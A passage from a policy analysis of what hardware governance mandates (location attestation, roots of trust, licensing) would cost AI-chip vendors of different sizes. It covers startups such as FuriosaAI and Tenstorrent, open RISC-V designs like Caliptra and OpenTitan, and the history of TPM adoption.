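FuriosaAI is a close match for the vendor with 20,000 chips. Seok's *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD* reported that the company received its first 4,000 RNGD chips from the factory in January 2026. FuriosaAI expects to make 20,000 in 2026 and over 40,000 in 2027, according to its press release on Design & Reuse, *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. If it sells them all, *N* is over 60,000, and a fixed cost of $5 million is about $83 a chip.

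A growing startup passes through the bottom row of the table. In February 2026, FuriosaAI was making only about 1,000 chips a month. A vendor whose product fails at that stage has paid the fixed cost and has hardly any sales to spread it over. Investors and lenders have to consider that risk when deciding whether to fund the next design.

Iluvatar CoreX is further along, with more than 52,000 chips delivered to over 290 customers by June 2025, according to uSMART. Chip sales brought in 922.6 million yuan in 2025, or about $128 million, so $5 million would be 4 per cent of one year's sales. The company can't easily cover that from profits, because it lost 1,003.7 million yuan that year, or 437.7 million on its own adjusted measure.

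Most other startups publish only how much they have raised. The largest recent round was Tenstorrent's $1.5 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B*), and the smallest was $43 million for TYLsemi, which designs custom AI chips (Wheatley, 2026, *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*). London's Fractile raised $720 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*), and SiMa.ai raised $150 million (Dotson, 2026, *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation*). The Dutch company Axelera raised $250 million in early 2026 and by November was reportedly in talks for another $400 million (Dina, 2026, *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*).

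| Startup | Latest completed round | $5 million as a share | Level 3 high case ($45.3 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYLsemi | $43 million | 12% | 105% |
| SiMa.ai | $150 million | 3.3% | 30% |
| Axelera | $250 million | 2.0% | 18% |
| FuriosaAI | $620 million | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Fractile | $720 million | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| Tenstorrent | $1.5 billion | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The table includes only startups that succeeded in raising money, so it is little guide to firms that tried and failed. Axelera and SiMa.ai also make chips for machines and robots outside data centres, and a mandate with a high performance threshold might not cover those chips. The better-funded startups could afford $5 million without much trouble. TYLsemi would have to spend an eighth of what it has raised, and new licensing hardware would cost more than the whole amount.

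### Six months late, with one product

A startup with no sales pays its staff from investors' money, so a delay uses up its cash. If it has *K* dollars, spends *b* a month and expects its first revenue in *n* months, it survives a delay of *d* months without new funding only if

$$K \ge b\,(n + d)$$

A startup with 40 engineers, each paid the $300,000 a year assumed for the design work, spends $1 million a month on salaries. A six-month delay would therefore cost it $6 million, more than the whole illustrative fixed cost. For a company with TYLsemi's $43 million, that is another 14 per cent of its funding. The real figure would be higher, since the company also pays for design software, test equipment and rent.

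Adding this $6 million to the lost profit from the earlier formula would double-count the cost of the delay. If competitors' chips arrive on a fixed date, the startup would have paid those salaries anyway, and its loss is the profit on the sales it misses. If its whole sales schedule moves back by six months, it keeps the sales, and its loss is the extra half-year of spending.

The terms of the startup's next funding round may matter more than either. FuriosaAI's investors valued it at $735 million in 2025 and about $2.9 billion in October 2026, after nine months of mass production, according to *FuriosaAI Series D* (Dina, 2026). To raise $50 million, the company would have had to sell 6.8 per cent of itself at the first valuation and 1.7 per cent at the second. Nobody can say how much of the increase came from shipping the chip, because demand for alternatives to Nvidia also grew. But if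 a delay forces a startup to raise money before its product ships instead of after, its owners could have to give up several times as much of the company.

Customers also take time to commit. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Gets a Rival*, LG, the Korean conglomerate, tested RNGD for seven months before approving it for FuriosaAI's first major contract. If a mandate changes the hardware after such tests, the customer may want to repeat some of them, which would delay the vendor beyond the time its engineers need.

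Fractile would be especially exposed to a delay in 2027, when it plans its first commercial deployments (Hart, 2026, *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch*). It has $720 million to cover one, though, and most firms at that stage have far less.

A vendor loses much less from a delay if it has an older product to sell. Iluvatar CoreX keeps one generation of chips in production while it designs the next. Its training chips brought in 583.7 million yuan in 2025. Losing all of those sales for half a year would cost about 158 million yuan ($22 million) at the company's average margin and raise its adjusted loss by more than a third. That is an upper limit, since customers could keep buying the earlier generation.

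The company has already had a disruption of this kind. According to Caixin Global, its chip-packaging service broke down from November 2024 to February 2025, and it had to move the work to another supplier. Its revenue still rose by 92 per cent in 2025. The experience of one company in a fast-growing and protected market doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to doubt that a few months' delay is fatal to every small vendor. The argument that a delay would be fatal is much stronger for a firm that has only one chip and has not yet sold any.

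### Why the burden may be serious

Besides covering the fixed costs, a small vendor has to find the engineers. Ten engineers are about 2 per cent of Iluvatar CoreX's research staff of 480, but a quarter of a startup with forty. The startup may have no security specialists and would have to compete with Nvidia and the cloud companies to hire them. If it moved its existing engineers to the mechanism instead, their usual work would fall behind, and the $5.5 million design estimate does not include the cost of that delay.

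A rush to the FIPS laboratories would also favour large vendors, which already have contracts and experience there. A startup making its first submission would probably make more mistakes and have less influence over its place in the queue, although public records of waiting times do not show whether small companies wait longer.

Chip companies' main objection is that they would lose customers. CSIS reports that large American chipmakers worry less about the technical cost than about the strategic risk that foreign buyers will see their products as tools of American regulation. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. CSIS also points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they were concerned about American control through its software.

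At a gross profit of $15,000 a chip, losing 333 sales would cost a vendor as much as the entire $5 million of engineering. That is 0.03 per cent of the large vendor's sales, 1.7 per cent of the middle one's and a third of the smallest one's. A startup with few customers could lose that much if one of them decided not to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that 86 per cent of Cerebras's revenue comes from two customers. The smaller of them, the Emirati company G42, accounted for 24 per cent in 2025, or about $122 million.

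Historical support for this argument is mixed. CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, both cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it. But Clipper let officials listen to conversations, whereas a location ping reveals roughly where a chip is. A licence that can stop a customer's work is closer to Clipper, so buyers may object much more strongly to Level 3 than to Level 1.

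A universal mandate would also change who gains from such objections. CSIS expects chip companies in countries such as France, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit from a rule that covers only American exports. If the rule covered the Dutch company Axelera as well as Nvidia, a wary customer could not avoid the mechanism by switching to Axelera. It could still buy from a country that had not joined, so if China stayed out, American and European startups would both lose sales.

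The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that the mechanisms would require extra components, use more power, and slow the chips down. This objection is weak for Levels 1 and 2, which have tiny effects on area and speed, but it is a good one against Level 4.

### Why it may be modest

CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre process and expects it to be over $700 million at 3 nanometres. The $5.5 million for a root of trust is about 1 per cent of the 5-nanometre cost, and even the $45.3 million for new licensing hardware is about 6 per cent of the 3-nanometre cost.

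Those totals do not fit every startup. RNGD is a 5-nanometre chip, and FuriosaAI had raised only $246 million when it closed its last funding round before mass production. That money had to support the whole company through two generations of chips. Unless FuriosaAI had other large sources of cash, RNGD must have cost well under half of CSIS's figure to design. The same $5.5 million is more than 2 per cent of everything FuriosaAI had raised by then. The argument from design cost still holds for Levels 1 and 2, but an estimate that uses Nvidia's budget for a startup will understate the burden by at least half.

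A startup that sells to Microsoft or Google may also need a root of trust even without a mandate. Leaving out that $5.5 million would cut the middle vendor's bill from $527 a chip to about $252 in the high case for Level 1, with 20 vendors sharing the landmark network.

Vendors can buy much of the rest. Rambus sells security processors that can authenticate a network connection while the chip starts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Infineon rejected programming its chips in a subcontractor's secure rooms and found a cheaper method. It puts a cryptographic key into each chip at its own factory, and the customer can later check the chip's origin without relying on paperwork. This doesn't show where the chip is now, but it provides the protected identity that a location check needs.

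These points support a modest cost estimate for Levels 1 and 2. They offer little support for one at Level 3, because customers have no reason to ask for a meter that limits them and nobody sells a tested block like the one Petrie proposes.

### What other regulation has cost firms of different sizes

No study has measured what hardware mandates cost accelerator vendors, but economists have studied how compliance costs in general vary with a firm's size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used records of occupations and their tasks to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on complying with regulation. The average share evidently depends on the method of counting. An earlier version, Trebbi and Zhang (2022), put it at 1.34 per cent, while the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* gives about 3 per cent from the later work.

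The pattern by firm size is more useful than the average. The share spent on compliance peaks at around 500 employees, where it is about 47 per cent greater than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent greater than in the largest. If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the share would be highest in the smallest firms and fall steadily as firm size increased.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible explanations from the economists: fixed costs, rules that vary with firm size, and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs help explain why the share falls from medium to large firms. The other two can explain why the smallest firms spend less, since many laws exempt them and inspectors may give them less attention.

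The accelerator startups Cerebras and Iluvatar CoreX are both near the size at which the burden peaks. Cerebras had 708 employees at the end of 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had 480 in research alone. Each is big enough to lose the usual exemptions but too small to spread the cost as Nvidia can.

The study probably understates the burden on a chip startup, because it counts only a firm's own employees. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite surveys in which outside advisers account for 8.7 per cent of compliance costs in manufacturing. Laboratories, consultants and government fees make up at least $200,000, or 22 per cent, of the estimated $900,000 cost of a FIPS certificate, and a startup without its own specialists would have to buy more outside help.

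The light burden on the smallest firms does not support a universal mandate either. They spend less at least partly because lawmakers and inspectors treat them more leniently, and requiring the same certificate before every vendor's first sale would end that leniency. The fixed costs would remain, and they would be largest relative to firm size for firms like TYLsemi.

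## How the rule would apply to open RISC-V designs

The cost estimates so far assume that one vendor designs a chip, pays for the mechanism and recovers the money through sales. In open hardware, one group may publish a design, another manufacture it and a third sell it. A mandate has to specify which of them must comply, and some have no revenue.

### Three things called open

RISC-V is an instruction set and contains no circuits. RISC-V International, a Swiss association, maintains the specification, and a company can build a processor that follows it and keep the design secret.

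A published processor design also includes circuit code, the text from which design software generates gates and wires. One example is the startup Esperanto Technologies' ET-SoC-1, an accelerator for running AI models. It has nearly 1,100 processor cores and nearly 24 billion transistors (WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At The ET-SoC-1*, 2021). The company Ainekko later acquired the design and launched publicly in October 2025 with plans to open it (Jon Peddie Research's *Ainekko acquires Esperanto IP*).

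According to *Esperanto lives on at AINekko* (2025), Ainekko first released a simulator, a driver, firmware and a programmer's manual. It planned to release the circuit code later, without the parts that Esperanto had licensed from other companies, such as the PCIe controllers that connect the chip to a server. Open Source For You's *Ainekko Turns Esperanto's AI Silicon Into Open Hardware For The World* implies that the circuit code was already out. A regulator would have to inspect the files to know how much of the chip an outsider could reproduce.

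A finished chip is a manufactured product, whatever its designers have published, so a mandate would apply to Tenstorrent as it would to any other vendor. The Californian startup sells accelerators with RISC-V cores, and its Blackhole model has 768 of them, according to RISC-V International's *Tenstorrent’s Blackhole chips boast 768 RISC-V cores and almost as many FLOPS*. Futurum Group's *Tenstorrent’s Galaxy Blackhole* calls the company's software fully open source, but customers cannot use that software to make the chip.

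### Who could have to comply

| Party | Example | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | RISC-V International | Add governance functions to the specification | Make chip designers use them |
| Author of a published design | Ainekko | Include a root of trust in the circuit code | Stop others from deleting it, or load keys into chips |
| Company that tapes out the chip | Tenstorrent | Build in the mechanism, load keys, supply samples to a laboratory | Control what other users of the same design make |
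| Seller | Tenstorrent, or an importer | Refuse to sell chips without the mechanism, and record buyers | Add a missing root of trust |

The rule would work poorly if it were aimed at the RISC-V standards body, because a chip's location reply depends on a protected key and the firmware around it, and an instruction set provides neither. Every existing version of the specification is also public, so designers could keep using one without the new functions.

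A duty on authors would apply to people who may never make a chip. They could add a root of trust to their files, but they have no production line to give each chip its own key and no chips for a laboratory to test against attack. In the United States they could also object on constitutional grounds. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects software source code, and a court might well treat circuit code the same way. The EU's product-security law already gives organisations that maintain open-source software lighter duties than it gives manufacturers.

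The rule should apply to the company that tapes out the chip, because that company chooses which blocks go into the final layout, arranges for the factory keys and pays for production. For example, a community publishes the design of OpenTitan, an open root of trust, while the chipmaker Nuvoton produces the chip and computer brands sell it inside Chromebooks. If OpenTitan were an accelerator, Nuvoton would be the company to regulate. When the company that taped out the chip is abroad, regulators could hold sellers responsible instead.

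Tenstorrent fills both roles and has customers in several jurisdictions. Futurum Group mentions deployments in Tokyo, Seattle and India, and Tenstorrent has announced a deal with the government of Cyprus. The company may also be sold. Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Tenstorrent Is Said to Draw Interest From Rivals* (2026) reported early talks with Intel and Qualcomm, though Tenstorrent's chief executive later denied a rumoured sale to Qualcomm for $8–10 billion, according to TechNews' *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？* (2026). A mandate would need to specify whether the duty to patch old chips passes to the buyer, and whether any relief for small firms ends with the sale.

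A performance threshold would exempt some published designs from the rule. *Accelerating ML Recommendation with over 1000 RISC-V/Tensor Processors on Esperanto’s ET-SoC-1 Chip* (Ditzel, 2022) gives a peak of 100 to 200 trillion operations a second. The American export rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying that rate, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. If these are 8-bit operations, as such figures usually are, the ET-SoC-1 scores at most 1,600. The rules put a chip of any size in the most restricted class if it scores 4,800 or more.

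### Public circuits and secret keys

Publishing the circuits of a root of trust need not weaken it. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An attacker who has read all of Caliptra's circuit code, for example, still doesn't know the random seed stored in any particular chip's fuses.

Publication also lets outsiders check for mistakes. With each Caliptra release, the project publishes its test cases and coverage reports, and independent firms use mathematical methods to check that the circuits behave as specified (Bryankel). NCC Group published its review of an early version. A foreign buyer who suspects that a governance mechanism hides an off-switch could read the published design, which is impossible with a proprietary block, but would still have to trust that the factory made the chip from that design.

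CHIPS Alliance excludes from Caliptra's threat model attacks that remove the lid of the chip's package or strip away the chip's layers. It includes attacks from outside the package, but describes the defences against power measurements and electrical interference as a "strong recommendation". A Level 2 mandate meant to resist a smuggling ring with a laboratory would therefore have to require more than a standard Caliptra block.

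Open roots of trust can also give owners more control than a regulator would want. Google advertises that OpenTitan's ownership-transfer feature gives the chip's owner full control of the update schedule. Caliptra can require both the manufacturer and the owner to sign new firmware. These are sensible protections for a cloud company, but under a location rule they would let an owner refuse an update that fixed a flaw in the tracking. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off the protection against old firmware, and the chip maker can leave it settable after sale. A vendor under a mandate would have to remove that option.

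### Deleting the governance block

Someone who wanted an ungoverned accelerator could download a published design and delete the root of trust before manufacture. At Level 2 this is a fairly small job, because the block sits beside the computing circuits. An engineer would remove it and change the start-up logic so that the chip starts without it. Petrie's embedded off-switches would be hard to remove from finished silicon, but a script could probably find and delete all 10,000 from published circuit code, where they would be lines of text.

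The remaining work is much harder. The evader has to license or redesign any missing parts, lay out the chip for a particular factory, verify the result, and pay for masks, wafers and packaging. The ET-SoC-1 is a single 7-nanometre chip, according to *Esperanto Technologies Begins Trailing 1,093-Core ET-SoC-1 RISC-V Machine Learning Accelerator*. Only a few companies can make 7-nanometre chips, among them TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC.

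A smuggling ring that wanted a few thousand GPUs would not attempt this. A company with state support might, but it could also design its own chip without a mechanism, as Huawei can. An open design would save such a company some engineering time, and the saving would matter more if somebody published a design that could compete with Nvidia's.

The factory is an obvious place to check for the mechanism. Under a rule the US Commerce Department adopted in January 2025, factories presume that an advanced logic chip falls into the controlled class 3A090. The presumption no longer applies if an approved designer vouches for the chip or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The ET-SoC-1 has nearly 24 billion, so it would qualify for the second exception. A similar rule could require factories' customers to declare that their designs contain the mechanism.

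Factories would struggle to verify such a declaration. They receive a layout of billions of shapes, and the same root of trust looks different in every chip because design software arranges its cells differently each time. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts factories that make other companies' designs, so Congress would have to remove that exemption before requiring them to check designs.

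An evader can avoid having a custom chip made by loading the design onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Columbia University maintains an open research platform that runs accelerator designs on FPGAs, including a design that Nvidia published. A user could load the same design with or without a governance block, and the FPGA's manufacturer would not know. This gap is small for now, because circuits run far more slowly on an FPGA than in a custom chip.

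It is also easier to recognise chips without the block than to prevent people from making them. A chip made from the public design files has no certificate from an approved manufacturer, so it cannot produce an attestation that a verifier would accept. Its owner can run it privately but cannot pass it off as compliant. To find such chips, a regulator would need legal authority to enter data centres and look for hardware that does not respond to attestation requests, as well as authority to send those requests.

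### Caliptra and OpenTitan as shared parts

Open designs can also make compliance cheaper. Caliptra and OpenTitan are complete roots of trust with RISC-V processors, and a startup can use either without paying a licence fee.

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A block inside a larger chip | A separate chip, or a block (the Darjeeling version) |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
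| Maintained by | A project within CHIPS Alliance | lowRISC, with Google and other partners |
| Products | Axiado's server-control chips; planned for Google, Microsoft and AMD chips | Nuvoton's chip in Chromebooks; planned for Google's data centres; Rivos's chip |
| Conditions on the name | An audit, with certain blocks unchanged | Unmodified designs or approved chips |

The Apache licence allows a company to use, change and sell the design without publishing its own changes. It also includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. In the earlier design-work example, the vendor paid an assumed $1 million licence fee and $4.5 million in salaries. Free circuits would eliminate the fee, which is 18 per cent of the total, but the vendor would still have to integrate the block.

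Shared maintenance is worth more over time. Google says OpenTitan has more than 275 contributors, who have made over 29,200 recorded changes to the code. A startup with no security specialists could not match that effort on its own design. A startup that uses OpenTitan still has to follow the project's security fixes and deliver them to customers, because correcting the public code does not update chips already in use.

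Caliptra's second controller is also a convenient place for governance firmware, because it runs the chip maker's own code and the core can sign messages for it. A vendor could write code for this controller to reply to location checks without changing the core. CHIPS Alliance supplies emulators, example start-up code and a small operating system for that work. Level 3 licensing would also require the vendor to design a connection from the controller to the computing circuits that an expired licence must stop.

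Companies are adopting Caliptra, but more slowly than early enthusiasm suggested. SemiAnalysis said Caliptra would be in "Every chip from Microsoft, Google, AMD, and Nvidia". A CHIPS Alliance document describes it as a "committed intercept", meaning a firm plan for a future product, for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. In late 2025, however, ABI Research wrote that none of the vendors it discussed had announced a specific product line with Caliptra, and that Nvidia also has its own root of trust for each family of chips.

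Axiado, a smaller company, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in a named product, which shows that a vendor can ship the block. Axiado's chips manage servers and are not AI accelerators, so they do not show that the block works smoothly beside an accelerator's computing circuits.

### Free code with conditions on the name

Caliptra's licence permits changes, but the project intends companies to adopt its reference code "as-is, without modification". To use the trademark, a vendor must leave the core, the fuse and life-cycle controllers, the recovery interface and the second controller unchanged, though it may add its own clocks, firewalls and sensors. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says a product must pass a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. Keysight sells these audits, but its description agrees with the project's own rules.

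OpenTitan has a similar arrangement. Its trademark policy lets people use the name for unmodified designs and for approved chips. A company can change the circuits and sell the result, but it cannot call it OpenTitan.

These conditions are useful to a regulator, since an unmodified block needs less review than one that every vendor has altered. They would become a problem if a law required "Caliptra" by name. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and control the trademark licence. If each has one vote, Nvidia and AMD, which both sell accelerators, could together block any major change. Under such a law, a startup would need its largest competitors' approval to enter the market. A rule that listed the required functions and accepted any block that performed them would avoid this.

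### Why free code does not bring a free certificate

A FIPS 140 certificate applies only to the versions it names, and its scope can be narrow. Version 11.1 of Apple's cryptographic software received four FIPS 140-3 certificates, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates*. Two were for Intel processors and two for Apple's own. In each pair, one certificate covered code that runs inside the operating system's core and the other covered code that runs outside it.

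Circuit code is even further from a finished module than software is. Two companies can start from identical Caliptra files and produce chips with different noise sources, memories, fuses and layouts. The laboratory has to test each company's chip because one noise source may be too predictable, or one layout may leak more of a key through its power consumption.

The Caliptra project helps with this but leaves certification to the chip maker. In its slides, the project describes the design as "FIPS 140-3 Ready" and lists compliance for the second controller's software under "Current Plan", but neither is a certificate. The chip maker must add several functions before applying for certification. For instance, a tester must be able to destroy the chip's secrets by setting every bit in the relevant fuses to one, and the chip must confirm that they were set.

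CHIPS Alliance requires authorisation to use the function that erases a chip's identity, because an attacker could otherwise use it to disable the chip. But if the owner of a governed chip holds that authorisation, they can erase its identity, and in a location registry the chip will look like any other that has stopped replying.

Work on certification continues, and the October 2026 programme from CHIPS Alliance (2026) includes a talk by Samsung engineers on the gaps between FIPS requirements and Caliptra's key management for storage drives. Accelerators may not need that feature, and leaving it out could simplify validation.

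Marketing can make it unclear whether a certificate covers a whole chip or only one part. Axiado says its cryptographic engine has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, but it says in the same announcement that customers can use this engine to bypass Caliptra, so the certificate does not validate the Caliptra block. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* requires a product that contains a validated module to use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside" and give the certificate number. A regulator should ask for that number and check what the certificate covers.

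Startups could still share much of the cost. A supplier could turn Caliptra into a finished layout for one factory process and sell the validated block to several vendors, charging for its work rather than for the circuits. A vendor could also buy a finished OpenTitan chip and put it on the circuit board, but CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate chip by inserting a device into its wiring.

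### University and hobby chips

Universities and hobbyists often make chips on shared production runs, in which many designs split the cost of one set of masks. If a research group receives 40 chips, the estimated $900,000 for a FIPS certificate would add $22,500 to the cost of each, and $5.5 million of design work would add another $137,500. No research grant for a student project would cover that, and most groups would stop making chips or work only in simulation.

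A performance threshold would spare nearly all open RISC-V designs. Even on a modern process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a research chip of 10 square millimetres has about a billion transistors, one-eightieth as many as the H100. Most shared manufacturing runs use much older processes, which fit fewer transistors in the same area. The danger is a rule that covers every chip "designed for AI" without a threshold, because it would apply to a student's small neural-network circuit as well as to a data-centre GPU.

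The mechanism would also hinder the research. Students learn by changing the firmware, reading internal signals and deliberately provoking faults, all of which a governance mechanism is meant to prevent. Shared manufacturing runs raise a legal difficulty. Tiny Tapeout, for example, combines many hobbyists' designs on a single chip. If the rule made whoever tapes out the chip responsible, that duty would fall on the organiser, who designed few of the circuits and could not vouch for all of them.

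Some research designs later become products. The rule could reasonably require a startup that commercialises one to add a root of trust at its first commercial tape-out, when it has to revise the layout anyway. A small-volume exemption for the earlier prototypes would reduce the rule's coverage only slightly, as long as an owner could not build a large cluster by ordering many exempt batches.

### Would open development move abroad?

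Opponents of a mandate can cite the organisation behind RISC-V, which moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after members worried that American trade restrictions could cut off their access to the technology. If a government made authors add tracking to their published designs, maintainers could move a project's legal home just as easily, and volunteers might contribute elsewhere. Foreign governments that want independent technology would have reason to help. Georg Sigl of Fraunhofer AISEC, which tested OpenTitan, calls open-source hardware "a vital component for the future of technological sovereignty".

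A strong argument against placing a duty on authors is that it would achieve little, because anyone could keep using the versions of their designs already online, and the Apache licence permits this.

The objection that open projects could move abroad is much weaker against a duty on products. A company that moved its code repository to Switzerland would still need the mechanism in any chip it sold in the United States. Designers could publish and collaborate as before. A company that left a shared project to avoid the mechanism would also lose the other members' bug fixes and tests, which are a large part of why Caliptra and OpenTitan appeal to small firms.

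Vendors that sell mainly to foreign governments have more reason to worry about losing sales. Cyprus might hesitate to buy a Tenstorrent chip that reported to an American agency, and a competitor could offer a chip that ran the same RISC-V software without reporting. Sharing control of the mechanism among several governments, or running the location service in the buyer's own region, would partly address that objection. Neither arrangement would affect a Chinese company that manufactured a public design at SMIC and sold the chips in China.

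## Checking the estimate against the Trusted Platform Module

Under something close to a universal mandate, nearly every new personal computer has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that stores keys and can sign statements about the software the computer has started. A separate TPM chip costs about $2 in bulk. An accelerator would need many of the same functions, but the estimates for small vendors reached hundreds or thousands of dollars per chip. Sales volume explains most of the difference, and the rest comes from which attackers the chip has to resist.

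### From an IBM option to a Windows requirement

IBM began putting security chips into business PCs in 1999. That year it also joined Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft in an alliance to write a common standard. The Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. By June 2004, according to a Trusted Computing Group briefing (2004), Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor were selling TPMs, and PCs that met the standard were on the market.

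PC makers adopted the chip largely by choice. Spooner reported in *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches* (2005) that Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Lenovo and others already offered it, and that the research firm IDC expected shipments to grow from about 20 million in 2005 to more than 250 million in 2010. A Lenovo executive predicted that it would be "cheaper to include it than to not".

The US Department of Defense then required its buyers to choose computers with a TPM wherever one was available, or justify the exception in writing. It set this rule in a memorandum dated 3 July, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007). The department explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) that most new equipment already had a TPM, and that nobody would have to add one to an old machine. A later instruction, *DoDI 8500.01* (2014), also covered tablets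 and smartphones, but required a TPM only where the department's security configuration guides called for one.

Microsoft's requirement affected far more buyers. From 28 July 2016, new models of Windows desktops and laptops had to include TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard, and have it switched on, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*. Existing models were exempt until their makers gave them a major hardware update. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quotes earlier, stricter wording that covered "all shipping devices", and reports that Microsoft would enforce the rule through its hardware certification programme. CIO's *Microsoft makes Windows 10 hardware change for PC security* reports that many new PCs already complied, and that low-cost models were the main exception.

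With Windows 11, released on 5 October 2021, Microsoft extended the requirement to people who wanted to upgrade a PC they already owned.

| Date | Step | Kind of rule | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | IBM's chip, then a common standard | Voluntary | Nobody |
| July 2007 | Defense Department memorandum | Purchasing rule | Military buyers, and so their suppliers |
| March 2014 | DoDI 8500.01 | Purchasing rule | The same, for more kinds of device |
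| July 2016 | TPM 2.0 in new Windows models | A dominant firm's terms | PC makers |
| October 2021 | Windows 11 | A dominant firm's terms | PC makers, and owners who wanted to upgrade |

None of these steps was a law. The 17 years between IBM's first security chip and Microsoft's rule also gave suppliers time to cut the price before the makers of the cheapest PCs had to pay it. A universal mandate with a one-year deadline would apply to every manufacturer before suppliers had that much time to cut the price.

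### The price of a separate chip

TPM makers and distributors publish prices, which makes this part of the history easier to check than the licence fees for accelerator security blocks.

| Date | Part | Price each | Quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Separate TPMs from four suppliers | Typically under $10 | "In volume" | LinuxSecurity |
| April 2004 | Atmel TPM 1.2 | $4.00 | 10,000 | EDACafe |
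| September 2004 | National Semiconductor TPM combined with an input/output chip, for desktops | $5.00 | 1,000 | Company release |
| 2026 | STMicroelectronics TPM 2.0 | $2.64 | 500 | STMicroelectronics |
| September 2026 | Infineon TPM 2.0 for PCs and servers | $2.00 | 5,000 | Mouser |

The early figures come from LinuxSecurity's *Crypto chip choices confound PC makers*, a copy of an Atmel announcement on EDACafe, and National Semiconductor's release, *PC Chip Will Protect Users From Hackers and Viruses* (2004). The recent figures come from STMicroelectronics' product page for the *ST33KTPM2X32DKJ1* and the distributor Mouser's list, *Security ICs / Authentication ICs*. The prices are for different quantities, but the bulk price has fallen by roughly half in 22 years, and by more after adjusting for inflation.

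National Semiconductor's price overstates the cost of the TPM because the part also replaced an input/output chip that the PC needed anyway. Broadcom similarly put a TPM into its network chips. Accelerator vendors would save money in the same way by placing a root of trust on a die they were already making.

The $2 also covers design, certification, packaging and the seller's profit, so the estimate of 64 cents for the silicon of a complete root of trust looks reasonable. The fixed cost per chip depends on how many chips are sold. Suppose a TPM supplier had the same fixed costs as the accelerator vendor in the earlier examples, $5.5 million for design and $0.9 million for a FIPS certificate. If four suppliers had split IDC's 20 million units equally in 2005, each would have had to recover $1.28 per chip to cover those costs from one year's sales. If they had split 250 million units, the figure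 would have been 10 cents. A vendor that sells 20,000 accelerators would have to recover $320 on each, and one that sells 1,000 would have to recover $6,400.

### Moving the TPM into firmware

A separate chip takes up space and uses power, which is a problem in small devices. Processor makers responded with the firmware TPM, which needs no extra chip. It is a program that performs the same functions in a protected mode of the main processor or in a controller beside it.

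Microsoft engineers describe the version for ARM-based Windows phones and tablets in *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2016). It ran on millions of devices, was much faster than the separate chips, and needed no changes to Windows or its applications. The work was difficult, though, because the specification for ARM's protected mode, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, does not guarantee secure storage, a private source of random numbers, a counter that survives a restart or a trustworthy clock. Raj and colleagues had to require some additional hardware, accept design compromises and slightly change how a few TPM commands behaved.

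Firmware licensing at Level 3 depends on several parts that ARM's specification leaves out. So a vendor whose chip has only an isolated processing mode could add identity and signing fairly cheaply in firmware, but would need new hardware for licensing.

Firmware TPMs also give up physical protection. wolfSSL's *Hardware vs Firmware TPM* concedes that a separate chip "still wins" against an attacker with access to the circuit board, although wolfSSL sells a firmware version. An integrated TPM, which is a dedicated block inside a larger chip, falls between the two and is the type most like a root of trust in an accelerator. According to AMI's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) 2.0 Brief Introduction*, integrated TPMs are not designed to resist tampering. The prices of the cheapest TPMs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of stopping smugglers who have access to a laboratory.

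### Three years to a certificate

Atmel's first TPMs show how long a Common Criteria evaluation could take. The revision history in Atmel's *AT97SC3201_ST* (2005), the security target for one chip, runs from a draft of 12 April 2002 to a version of 21 February 2005. The US National Information Assurance Partnership's *Atmel AT97SC3201 Trusted Computing Module (TPM) Validation Report* (2005) is dated 8 April 2005, just under three years after the first draft. The evaluators were probably not busy throughout, since Atmel issued no new version between June 2002 and July 2003. Atmel made several of the later revisions in response to the evaluators' comments.

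Atmel could sell TPMs before receiving the certificate. It had announced that production samples of the next model, the AT97SC3202, would be available in April 2004, a year before the older chip's validation report. If certification had been required for sale, the older chip would have reached the market after its successor was ready.

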